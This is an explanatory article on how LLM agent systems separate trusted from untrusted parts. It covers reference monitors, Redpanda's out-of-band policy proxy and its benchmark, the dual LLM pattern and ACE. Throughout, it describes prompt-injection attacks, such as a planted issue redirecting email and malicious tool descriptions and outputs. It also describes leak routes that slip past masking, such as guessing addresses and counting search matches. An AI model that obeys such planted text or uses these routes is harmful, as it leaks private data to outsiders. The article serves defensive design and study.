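# Trusted and untrusted components in LLM agents: which parts of the system may override which

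## What trusted, untrusted and override mean in an agent system

An LLM agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, searching databases, sending messages and running programs. The model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Because some of the text the model works from comes from strangers, many designers do not let its choices take effect unchecked. They add other parts that can stop or change what the model proposes, such as permission rules, a proxy in front of the tools, a sandbox that limits which files and networks a program can reach, a second model, or a person. The security of the whole system then depends on which parts may overrule which, and on whether the overruling parts still work when they are needed. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from work on shared mainframe computers about fifty years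 ago.

### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the issues in one engineering project and email the summary to a colleague, Ruth. An issue is a bug report or request filed in a tracker such as Jira or GitHub. An outsider filed one of these issues and wrote in it that summaries of this project must also go to another address, which the outsider controls.

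The planner is the language model that decides what the agent should do next. It receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, but it cannot open the tracker itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call. Code outside the model performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Here the first call names the tool that lists issues and gives the project as its argument. The dispatching software parses the call, attaches the credential that the organisation issued to the assistant, and passes it to the tracker, which checks the credential and returns the issues. The planner then reads the text of the issues, including the planted sentence. It writes the summary and emits another call, to the mail tool, with the recipients and the body as arguments.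 If it has followed the planted sentence, the recipients include the outsider.

Software can intervene before a tool runs, or after it returns a result but before that result can influence the next call. Who can intervene depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. Developers can put their own check in front of a client tool, but have to rely on the provider's check for a server tool.

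### Trusted means relied on

In security engineering, a component is trusted if its failure would break the guarantee the system offers, and untrusted if that guarantee holds no matter what the component does. The trusted components together make up the trusted computing base (TCB). A trusted component isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a badly written recipient filter is trusted if it is the only thing that stops the planner from emailing the outsider.

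Trust in this sense is a liability, because somebody has to make sure that each trusted part is correct. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explains why this is hard to do by ordinary testing. An error that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Finding it takes something like line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small and simple design. Their principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges the job needs, also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

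Which components belong to the TCB depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is that the assistant sends mail only to Ruth, the code that checks recipients is trusted and the planner is not, because the guarantee holds whatever address the planner writes. If the guarantee is that the summary is accurate, the planner is trusted, because a recipient check can't catch errors in the summary.

Published lists of trusted parts differ partly for this reason. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy, built at Redpanda Data, that sits between agents and their tools. They trust the platform, the proxy, the connector that translates tool calls into terms the rules can use, the person who sets the data policy, and the backend that executes the call. They don't trust the model, its prompt, the text that tools return or any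 argument the agent writes. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) also calls the language model an untrusted code generator, but puts its weights and system prompt inside the trusted computing base (TCB), defined more broadly as everything that would undermine the system's security if compromised. Both positions are coherent, but a design that depends on the weights being sound has a trusted component that nobody can inspect line by line.

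### The reference monitor

The idea of one small part that checks everything goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Earlier protection aimed to keep outsiders out, but Anderson's panel assumed the adversary was a legitimate user who could write and run arbitrary programs. The defence therefore had to be part of whatever controlled how those programs ran. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

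Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough that one can be sure its analysis and tests are complete. A passage on certification adds that nobody must be able to circumvent it, which gives the four properties in common use today: always invoked, non-bypassable, tamper-proof and verifiable. The first two differ when there is a route around the mechanism. Suppose every call to the mail tool passes through a recipient check, but the assistant can also reach a mail server directly from a command line. The check is invoked on every mail-tool call, but the outsider still gets the summary because the assistant can send it from the command line.

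Such designs tend to fail when some programs are exempt from the check. Anderson reasoned that those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. His example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that confinement while most of the operating system was running, including when it acted on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. A developer who lets one supposedly harmless tool skip the check has the same problem on a smaller scale, because that tool becomes part of the security apparatus.

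Saltzer and Schroeder gave the rule of constant checking its usual name, complete mediation, which means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. They drew implications from it that apply to agents with little change. The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Remembered approvals deserve suspicion because the authority behind them may have changed. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. Millstone and colleagues meet that last requirement by having the platform attach the agent's identity outside the arguments that the agent writes, because an agent that could state its own identity could avoid the narrower rules meant for it. They also point out that hiding a tool from the planner's list does not replace mediation, since a hidden tool may still be callable.

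### What the planner may do, and what has to stay intact

Millstone and colleagues therefore use a threat model in which the planner may propose any call and any arguments it can express, whether because of an attack, a model failure or ordinary pursuit of the task. Their guarantees do not depend on telling these causes apart, which is useful in practice. Someone who finds an outside address in the mail log may never learn whether the planner followed planted text, made a mistake or inferred that a contractor should have a copy, but a recipient check gives the same result in all three cases.

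The attack in the example is a prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction planted in material it reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user directly tricks a model into producing something embarrassing. The injection here is also indirect, because the attacker has no access to the assistant and only writes something it will later process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, he notes that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and advises designers to focus on deterministic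 safeguards that constrain what the system can do.

A safeguard of that sort is a fixed check, meaning a rule that ordinary code evaluates outside the model, with the same answer for the same action and state. A learned check, such as a classifier or a reviewing model, is right only with some probability. Willison criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security and an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. However, a fixed check enforces its policy (the written rules it applies) even when the policy is wrong.

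Millstone and colleagues assume that the enforcement parts stay intact. Their attacker may set the task, influence what a tool returns, try repeatedly, encode requests, or piece a secret together over several steps, but cannot alter the policy, forge the agent's identity or route around the proxy. They exclude compromise of the platform or the proxy, malicious policy authors and supply-chain attacks. Yet supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised outside services are three of the five classes of adversary in Dehghantanha's survey, and none of them needs to deceive the planner. A guarantee that assumes intact enforcement is still useful against the other two classes, outsiders who send prompts and attackers who plant content. Against the first three, it holds only if they have not compromised the enforcement parts.

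### Why valid credentials do not settle the matter

An agent needs more than the access control that trackers and mail servers already provide, because they check credentials, and a credential covers more than one job. In a nearly identical example from Millstone and colleagues, an agent has to summarise one project's issues, but its service credential can read many projects. The tracker treats a read of any of them as valid, though only one is part of the assignment. Standards exist for issuing narrower access tokens, and they help when the authorisation service has information about the assignment and every backend can enforce the narrower access. The mail server has even less basis for refusing a request, since the assistant may send mail and the outsider's address is valid.

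The general form of the problem is called the confused deputy, after an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare that Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler there had a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the right licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information. No single line of the compiler was wrong, and the code had been correct until somebody added the licence. The obvious repairs, such as forbidding that directory or that file name, either blocked legitimate uses or missed other sensitive files. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and had no way to keep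 them apart.

His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, so the confusion cannot arise. Like the compiler, an assistant holds the organisation's credential while handling text from its user and from anyone who can file an issue. David C doubts that capabilities would solve the problem for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk designers can reduce but not remove. He seems right about the planner itself. A programmer can specify which authority a program uses for each write, whereas a planner chooses an email's recipients based on everything it has read. Capabilities can still be used outside the planner, for instance in a mail tool that accepts only addresses the user supplied.

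### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A confused deputy can leak private data when it combines three ordinary features, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The assistant in the example has all three as soon as the tracker holds anything confidential. Willison cites a similar real case, an exploit against GitHub's official connector for agents. The connector could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there. Data can also leave through a web request, an image that loads from an outside server, or a link that the user clicks. Vendors have fixed most of the reported cases by blocking the channel that let the data out.

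A secret can leak without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues observe that a read can put a secret into the model's context and an ordinary send can carry it out, so they want the policy to remove or gate one of those steps. Restricting the send may not be enough. If an issue contains a database password and the planner faithfully quotes it, a rule that allows mail only to Ruth still lets the password reach her. Stripping the password from the tracker's reply would prevent that. The trifecta tests only for leaks, so it misses other kinds of damage. Hardy's billing file was overwritten without anyone disclosing it, and an assistant with no outside channel could still delete every issue in the project.

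### Five kinds of override

To override, in an agent system, is to refuse, narrow, hold, replace or undo another component's decision.

| Override | Effect on the planner's proposal | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The call does not run | The mail tool rejects a message to the outsider |
| Narrow | Only part of it takes effect | A request for every project's issues returns one project's |
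| Hold | The call waits for a decision outside the planner | A message to an unfamiliar address waits for the user |
| Replace | Something different runs | Software puts Ruth's address in place of the outsider's |
| Undo | The call runs and a later step reverses it | The tracker restores an issue that the planner edited |

Narrowing and replacing can look alike in code, but a mistaken narrowing leaves the agent with less than it needed, while a mistaken replacement causes an effect that neither the user nor the planner asked for. A component that makes replacements therefore needs closer scrutiny. Millstone and colleagues use a proxy that does both, since it can cap the records a query returns or change the arguments of a write.

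In their account, a held call must wait on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and only an authorised approver may release it. The approval must cover every part of the request that the policy cares about; otherwise the planner could get approval for one message and send another. If no decision arrives, the call is refused. This resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different parties so that no single deception can open it.

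Unlike the other kinds of override, undoing happens after the harm. It can restore an edited issue if the tracker kept the old version, but it can't help once an outsider has read a mail. Someone also has to notice the harm. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records of a breach because a clever attacker can erase the damage and the record together. The planner must therefore be unable to alter or delete the logs and earlier versions that an undo depends on.

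All five restrict or correct what some other part has allowed. Granting permission for a call is a separate power, which in the design of Millstone and colleagues belongs only to the owner of the data. The builder of a particular agent may add rules that remove permissions, but none that restore what the owner withheld. Calls are denied by default, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to cause a refusal that somebody complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows calls that should be refused and may go unnoticed.

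The distinction also affects where a learned check can be placed. If a classifier runs after the rule about recipients and can only refuse messages, it may block harmless mail or miss a suspicious message, but it cannot add the outsider to the permitted addresses. If it can approve addresses that the rule forbids, the guarantee about recipients depends on the classifier, which is then part of the TCB. Even a component that can only refuse is trusted for whatever it alone prevents. For example, if only the classifier checks message bodies for passwords, keeping passwords out of the mail depends on it entirely.

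## A tool proxy whose limits only the data owner can widen

Millstone and colleagues call their proxy design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). An in-band rule is part of the text that the model processes, such as an instruction to read only one project's issues. An out-of-band rule sits in infrastructure that the agent cannot alter or bypass. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) explains why the group, which works at the data company Redpanda, put its rules there. If only an instruction keeps an agent to one user's records, nothing stops it from reading other users' records once it misreads the instruction or follows planted text. A confidentiality label on a record has the same weakness, because it works only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and acts on it.

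Redpanda sells such a proxy, so the authors have a commercial interest in the results below. Help Net Security's *Redpanda brings identity, policy control, and data governance to AI agents* (2026) lists Akidau as the company's chief technology officer. Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) announced the proxy in August as the Out-of-Band Policy Engine. The proxy's limits hold because the planner can't change or avoid them, whether or not it can read them. The announcement goes too far when it argues that a policy the agent can see is only a suggestion. According to Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* (2026), the gateway adds its limits on arguments to the tool's published description, so that agents have them before they call the tool.

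### From tool call to filtered response

When the assistant calls the tool that lists issues, the platform first identifies the agent by a credential that the platform itself issued. In a demonstration by Akidau and colleagues, an agent that manages investment portfolios asks for a client's holdings without naming the client. The gateway determines the client from the agent's identity and adds it to the request, so the planner has no argument in which to name a different client.

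A connector then translates the call into typed terms: an action (list), a kind of resource (issue), and named fields for the arguments and the response. Rules can refer only to what this translation exposes, so an action or field missing from it leaves a gap in the policy. Many tools connect to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to fill the gap by writing a description of the output and keeping it consistent with what the server actually returns.

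At the gate, rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies, produce one of three results. Deny ends the exchange, defer holds the call for a decision from outside the agent, and permit lets it continue. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026), the commercial product refuses any request that no permit rule matches. It also refuses a request if any forbid rule matches, however many permit rules match, or if a forbid rule produces an error.

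The proxy then shapes the request. For a read, it can add a condition to the query or reduce the number of records requested. For a write, it can remove fields that the agent may not set. If the gate returned defer, the proxy stores the shaped request and sends nothing to the backend. If the gate permitted the request, the proxy sends it to the tracker under the service credential, and the tracker returns a raw response that may contain more data than the agent should have.

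The proxy shapes that response before any of it reaches the model. If B is the raw response, the model receives

Clean(Encode(Mask(Select(Filter(B)))))

which reads from the inside out. The proxy drops the records that fail the policy's conditions, keeps only the approved fields, masks sensitive values inside those fields, encodes the result and cleans the surrounding message. Filtering comes before field selection because a rule may need a field that the model must not receive. For example, the proxy can keep only the issues assigned to one team and then remove the assignees' names.

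### Who can widen the limits

The service credential sets the outer limit, since no rule in the proxy can make the tracker return what the credential does not cover. Within that limit, only the data owner's policy can permit a call. The agent's policy, which comes from whoever builds that agent, can only take away from what the owner permits. If an agent has no policy of its own, the owner's applies by itself. Millstone and colleagues express this with sets. Let T(X) be all the exchanges that X allows, counting both what the agent may send to the backend and what it may get back. Then

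T(owner's and agent's policies together) ⊆ T(owner's policy alone)

and any exchange that actually happens must lie both in the smaller set and in T(credential).

This lets an organisation add agents without asking the owner to review each one. Redpanda says the owners of a data source set its ceiling once, and it then applies to any agent connected later. A careless builder can make an agent less useful but can't give it data beyond the ceiling. *AgentCap* (2026) applies the same principle to delegation, where a token's budget, lifetime and remaining depth can only shrink as one agent passes it to another.

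The guarantee covers only added restrictions. Cedar treats several permit rules in one policy as alternatives, so a new permit rule from the owner can raise the ceiling. A new permit rule in the agent's policy can restore something the agent's builder had excluded, but only up to the ceiling. A permission can also grow without anyone editing it, since a rule that permits reading every kind of resource would cover new kinds as the vendor adds them. Redpanda therefore refuses to save a broad permit rule unless it names the type of resource. It accepts the equivalent forbid rule because extending a prohibition to new types is safe.

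The approver of a held call can't widen the limits either. In the full design, the proxy keeps an unchangeable copy of the call, which the approver can only accept or reject before a deadline. Approval adds nothing to the backend credential. An approver who wants a smaller change has to reject the call and wait for another.

A hold is reliable only if the information that triggers it is accurate. In the demonstration by Akidau and colleagues, a trade above a dollar threshold waits for a person, but a compromised agent could avoid the hold by understating the trade's value. They claim this is impossible because the comparison happens after the agent has produced its recommendation. But in their own description, the value being compared is an estimate the agent writes into that recommendation. To stop a compromised agent from avoiding the hold, the platform would have to calculate the value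 itself from the number of shares and the market price.

### Combining rules with a meet

When several rules match a call, OBPE combines them with an operation called a meet. The meet of two values is the loosest value that is no looser than either of them. At the gate, where the values run from deny through defer to permit, this is simply the lowest:

g = g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ = min(g₁, …, gₙ), with deny < defer < permit

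Each gᵢ is the result of one matching rule, and ∧ is the meet. A permit combined with a defer gives defer, and a single deny makes the whole result deny. Before combining the results, the proxy checks that at least one permit rule in the owner's policy matches the call. If none does, the result is deny, regardless of the agent's policy.

The meet takes a different form for other kinds of limit. For two numerical caps it is the smaller number, for two lists of approved fields it is the fields on both lists, and for two conditions on a query it is the requirement that both be true. If the planner asks for 500 issues from a tracker whose owner caps responses at 100, and the agent's builder has set a cap of 20, the limit is 20.

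| Part of the call | Planner asks for | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | List issues | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Number of records | 500 | At most 100 | At most 20 | At most 20 |
| Which issues | All open issues | Engineering projects | One team's issues | That team's open engineering issues |
| Fields | All | Title, status, assignee | Title, status, comments | Title, status |

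The planner still gets at most 100 records if the builder raises the agent's cap to 250 or deletes it. The comments stay hidden even though the agent's policy lists them, because the owner never released them. The proxy counts the records after the tracker has replied, so the cap holds even if the tracker returns more records than requested.

A meet gives the same result whatever the order of the rules, and repeating a rule changes nothing. Adding a restriction can lower the result or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Millstone and colleagues use these properties to prove that a fixed set of rules leads to one plan for each call, that further restrictions can't enlarge the plan, and that the agent's policy can't take it past the owner's ceiling. The proofs cover what a plan permits, not which records a query returns. With only the owner's cap, the tracker might return the 100 newest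 engineering issues. If the agent's policy then limits the query to one team, the planner's 20 results may include an old issue that was not among those 100, though the owner's policy allowed it all along.

### Restrictions that are harder to combine

Partial masks don't fit this scheme well because one doesn't always reveal strictly less than another. For example, one mask may show the last four characters of an account number and another the first three. OBPE applies partial masks in a fixed order and lets a full redaction replace any of them. This makes the output repeatable, but the proof that restrictions only ever narrow doesn't cover partial masks. Rules that search free text for patterns, such as the usual form of a password or key, may also miss some secrets.

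Adding a condition to a query can also fail to restrict all of the results. Suppose the planner asks for issues "in project A or in project B", and the proxy appends "and assigned to this team". Most query languages bind "and" more tightly than "or", so without brackets the combined query returns every issue in project A plus the team's issues in project B. The proxy has to make the condition apply to the whole query, or refuse the call if it can't.

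Writes are even harder to restrict, because removing something from a write does not always make it more restrictive. Some systems keep a stored value when an update omits it, while others erase it. Lowering a number makes a refund smaller, but it weakens a minimum password length. OBPE therefore relies on the connector's description to state which fields the proxy can safely omit and whether a lower or higher number is stricter. If a description is wrong, the proxy can cause damage that the planner never proposed, so these descriptions belong to the TCB along with the policy.

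Redpanda, the commercial product, by default denies a call if a masking rule looks for a field that the response doesn't contain, because the rule may no longer work. Otherwise, a supplier who renamed "email" to "contact_email" would silently expose every address. However, this default also means that a harmless change to a tool can stop an agent from working until somebody updates the rule.

### What the benchmark measured

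Millstone and colleagues first tested whether their code combined rules as the proofs require. They planted errors in the combining logic, and their tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour. They then ran a benchmark of 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system that companies use for support tickets. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each task ran three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

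In the main comparison, both sides get a prompt with six rules for handling data, but only one side gets the proxy. The comparison uses logs to count a trace failure if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change reached the backend. Two language models separately judged whether an agent did its job, which is less clear-cut. The table gives the rates across all four models, and the last two rows use Claude Opus 4.8's judgments.

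| Outcome | No data-handling rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt, plus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change reached the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

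The written rules mainly changed the final answers. Agents quoted protected values far less often, but in more than half of the trials the values still entered their context, where they could influence the next call. The proxy kept the values out of the context because it acted before the model received the data.

Similar tasks were grouped by scenario. Most groups held one task, but the largest held 12 of the 71, so weighting each group equally gives a fairer estimate than the raw drop in trace failures of 57.4 percentage points. The weighted drop is 41.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9, and each of the four models showed a clear reduction. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock backend mishandled a query after the proxy had added a condition, a fault similar to the query problem above. The filter became broader in 65 of those trials. Excluding all 116 lowers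 the estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points.

For 20 of the tasks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 play an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with the prompt alone, and in 2 of 227 with the proxy. It had no description of the proxy or its policy and did not probe the connectors for faults, so the result shows resistance to persistent persuasion more than to an attacker who studies the enforcement code.

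A further experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the protections one at a time. Controls on whole records prevented trace failures in only 46.7% of trials, because a permitted record can still contain a secret. Removing protected fields raised the rate to 69.4%. Adding whole-field masking and write guards raised it to 88.6%, and adding a pattern search of the remaining text raised it to 100%. These results support filtering the response as well as checking the call, although the 100% rate holds only for the secrets planted in these tasks.

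The researchers also tried a second model in place of the proxy. It read each message from the Sonnet agent and could replace it. Trace failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the tools had already returned data or changed records by then. The second model also required 930 extra model calls. This result is evidence against reviewing an agent's messages after it has acted, but the benchmark did not test a reviewing model that could stop calls before they ran.

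### Why useful work rose while fulfilment fell

Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but safe and useful completions rose. Fulfilment measures only whether the agent did what the request called for, even if the policy should have prevented it. A completion counts as safe and useful only if the agent does the allowed part of the work, there is no trace failure, and the answer doesn't reveal protected facts by rewording them.

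With the prompt alone, the judge rated about 79 of every 100 trials as fulfilled but only 22 as safe and useful, because most of the fulfilled trials involved a leak or a forbidden change. With the proxy, it rated about 61 as fulfilled and 59 as safe and useful. When each scenario group has equal weight, the gain in safe and useful completions is 21.8 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 35.2. The gain is 19.1 points with GPT-5 as the second judge. No human checked the judgements, and GPT-5 was also one of the models under test.

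Part of the fall in fulfilment comes from how the researchers built the tasks. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the correct response was to deny or hold the call, but the scoring still counted the requested operation as work to complete. No agent behind the proxy fulfilled any of these, so even a perfect agent could have reached only 59 out of 71, or 83%. Fulfilment was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the proxy should let a narrowed call through, which suggests that narrowing sometimes stopped agents from completing the task.

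Only five tasks needed no intervention, and agents fulfilled those 90% of the time. Five tasks are too few to estimate the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a check blocks. That rate matters because most calls in an ordinary office would presumably be harmless. Without it, a company can't use the benchmark to estimate how much work it would lose by installing the proxy.

### What filtering does not hide

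Across 1,065 trials with the full proxy, four final answers contained an exact email address that the proxy had kept out of the model's context. The agents had worked it out from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual email format, in some cases while explaining why they would not disclose it. If an owner releases the names and the format, hiding the address gives little protection, and a better filter on the address field would not help.

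Another agent extracted information by counting matches. The policy masked an email field in the responses, but the agent could still search by that field, and the backend checked each search against the real values. A search for addresses containing "@partner" matched two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" matched one each. The agent reported those counts. No exact value had appeared, so the logs recorded no trace failure, and the 0.2% rate excludes this case. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1970s, when Denning and others showed that someone could single out a person in a database by combining permitted totals.

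Filtering removes a value from one response, but a count can still reveal information about that value. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that everything the agent can observe stay the same between two runs that differ only in the hidden value. The count violates this because changing Yara's address could change it from one to zero. Each such count answers a yes-or-no question, and ten well-chosen questions are enough to pick one value out of about a thousand. The guessed addresses don't violate noninterference, because the agent would have written the same guess if the hidden address had been different. A system could therefore satisfy noninterference and still allow a correct guess.

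Millstone and colleagues claim only that a removed or fully redacted value is absent from the response. They suggest rounding counts, refusing searches that match very few people, and limiting how many related searches an agent may make, but they tested none of these. Banning every search on a hidden field would be too broad, because the owner's own filters may need such fields. The proxy would have to distinguish the policy's conditions from the planner's.

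Filtering can also make an honest summary wrong. An agent that receives 20 issues may report that the project has 20 issues, even though the proxy withheld 300 more. A warning about missing records would help, but it would also reveal that protected records exist.

### What the evaluation left out

Much of the evidence concerns reads. The released prototype can remove forbidden fields from certain Jira updates, and the benchmark tested this. The prototype's code for dropping other fields from a write and for lowering numerical arguments ran only in artificial tests, because neither mock system declared the facts that the code needs. Millstone and colleagues say their production system covers more kinds of write, but they offer no measurements of it.

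Human approval is further from being tested. The prototype can hold a call, but it never sends one on after approval. Approving from its stored copy would also be unsafe, because the copy leaves out the query parameters and two requests for very different records could look identical to the approver. The production version is supposed to keep a complete copy, authenticate the approver and ensure that an approved call runs only once. The benchmark tested none of these steps, which a hold depends on when an agent tries to send money or delete records.

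The benchmark also left out rules that depend on earlier calls. In the worked example, the cap of 20 issues applies to each call, so an agent could page through every issue the policy lets it see. Preventing this requires a rule that counts records over a whole day or session, using a history the agent can't alter. The same kind of rule could limit repeated searches on a masked field. The researchers describe such rules as part of the production system, but the prototype does not run them.

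No proxy can correct an owner who permits too much. Automatic analysis can find contradictory rules, but not rules that differ from what the organisation wants. Redpanda's *Manage AI agents like code with GitOps* recommends reviewing an agent's prompt, permissions and data policies together before they take effect, which gives a colleague a chance to notice such mistakes. Even an approved rule may not be enforced everywhere. Redpanda's August documentation still describes data policies as a preview feature, and some gateways do not enforce them. An administrator can save a rule on one of these gateways, and only a "Not enforced here" badge shows that it has no effect on live calls.

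## Designs in which a model's authority depends on what it has read

Redpanda's proxy applies the same limits to the planner from the first tool call to the last, but an outsider can influence the planner only through text the planner reads. When the assistant receives the request to summarise a project's issues for Ruth, it has not yet read anything written by outsiders. After it reads the issues, an outsider's text may determine which recipient it chooses. Several designs therefore let a model direct the system before it reads untrusted material and limit that power afterwards. These designs depend on provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from. Software outside the model has to keep this record because a misled model could misreport it.

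### A planner that doesn't read and a reader that can't act

Willison proposed a split of this kind in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds on that pattern and lists the pattern's elements as privileged planning, quarantined processing and opaque references.

In the running example, the planner requests the issues from the tracker, but ordinary software stores the reply and gives the planner only a name for it, such as ISSUES. The planner then has a second, quarantined model summarise ISSUES. That model reads the planted sentence but has no tools, and the software stores its answer as SUMMARY. Finally, the planner calls the mail tool to send SUMMARY to Ruth, and the software replaces the name with the text as the message leaves. The outsider can't add a recipient, because no model that has read the issue chooses recipients. The same model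 can fill both roles, since only their inputs and tools differ.

The outsider still has some influence over what Ruth reads. The quarantined model might leave a serious bug out of its summary, or include an instruction for Ruth to forward the summary to the outsider's address. The split also fails if untrusted text reaches the planner by another route, such as an error message that quotes an issue.

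### ACE: a plan fixed before anything is read

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) applies the idea to tools whose makers may be hostile. It assumes an attacker who completely controls one or more installed tools, including their code, output, declared formats, names and descriptions. It treats the user's request as fully trusted.

Their attacks on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each tool in isolation, show why such a strong threat model is needed. IsolateGPT lets one model read the tools' descriptions while planning and another read their outputs between steps. In these attacks, the user wants fares from two ride services, MetroHail and QuickRide, and QuickRide is malicious. When QuickRide's description included an instruction not to use MetroHail, the planner left MetroHail out. When QuickRide's output specified a false fare for MetroHail,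 the user saw $85 instead of the $54 MetroHail had quoted. A third message, claiming that fare calculators were fronts for drug dealing, caused the system to stop with a vague error.

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases. In the first, a model that sees only the request, plus an optional trusted note about the setting, writes a short program. It doesn't know which tools exist, so it invents the ones it would like to have. For the running example, the program might be:

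```
issues = ListIssues("engineering project")
summary = SummariseText(issues)
SendEmail("Ruth's address", summary)
```

In the second phase, ACE matches each invented tool to an installed one. It discards tools whose descriptions are too dissimilar, and then a model judges each remaining pair separately, so QuickRide's description can't affect the judgement on MetroHail. In the third phase, the program runs with each tool in its own container, and a trusted orchestrator carries messages between them. ACE handles a tool's output only as data of a declared type. QuickRide's paragraph about drug dealing isn't a number, so the user gets a type error for QuickRide and a correct fare from MetroHail. The planted sentence in the tracker is valid text and would pass the type check, but the program never uses that text to set a recipient.

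Before the program runs, a fixed check traces where its data could go. Each piece of data carries a label listing the kinds of sensitive information it may contain, such as financial or medical, and each tool has a clearance for certain kinds. With labels of this sort, a tool f may receive inputs x₁ to xₙ only if

label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ) ⊆ clearance(f)

The output then takes f's whole clearance as its label, because it may contain anything the tool was allowed to read. A program that loads bank details and passes them to a mail tool with clearance only for personal information fails the check. Labels also spread indirectly, so if a program writes 0 or 1 depending on the first character of a secret, the digit inherits the secret's label. ACE repeats the analysis of loops until the labels stop changing, because data fetched on one pass may leak on the next.

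The first model belongs to the TCB, and Li and colleagues call it the most privileged and trusted component. If it misunderstands the request and names the wrong recipient, later phases will carry out the mistake unless the labels happen to forbid it. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) warn in *ACE*, an earlier version of the paper, that the check misses leaks from any source the user forgot to label.

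The enforcement has gaps too. Li and colleagues don't formally prove that the privacy check is sound, because the programs use a restricted form of Python whose behaviour is complex. The orchestrator also doesn't track which line the program has reached. If an attacker took over the program's container, the orchestrator would still handle every tool call but could not check whether a call belonged to the plan.

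### What the ACE experiments measured

Li and colleagues ran ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text telling the agent to call one of 52 attacker tools. No attacker tool ran with any of the models they used. ACE writes its plan before reading any tool output, so an output can't add a tool to the plan, and the result mostly confirms that the code follows the design. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that other researchers had trained to ignore instructions in data still followed 7% of the attacks.

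On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE called attacker tools three times in 2,000 trials. Each time, the tool's description suited the request. For example, ACE picked an attacker's market analysis tool to answer a question about investing. Li and colleagues don't count these calls as violations, because the injected text did not cause them. But under their threat model an attacker can write any description, and so can get a hostile tool into the plan by describing it as useful. ACE then limits the tool to the data its clearance allows, but can't ensure that its answer is true.

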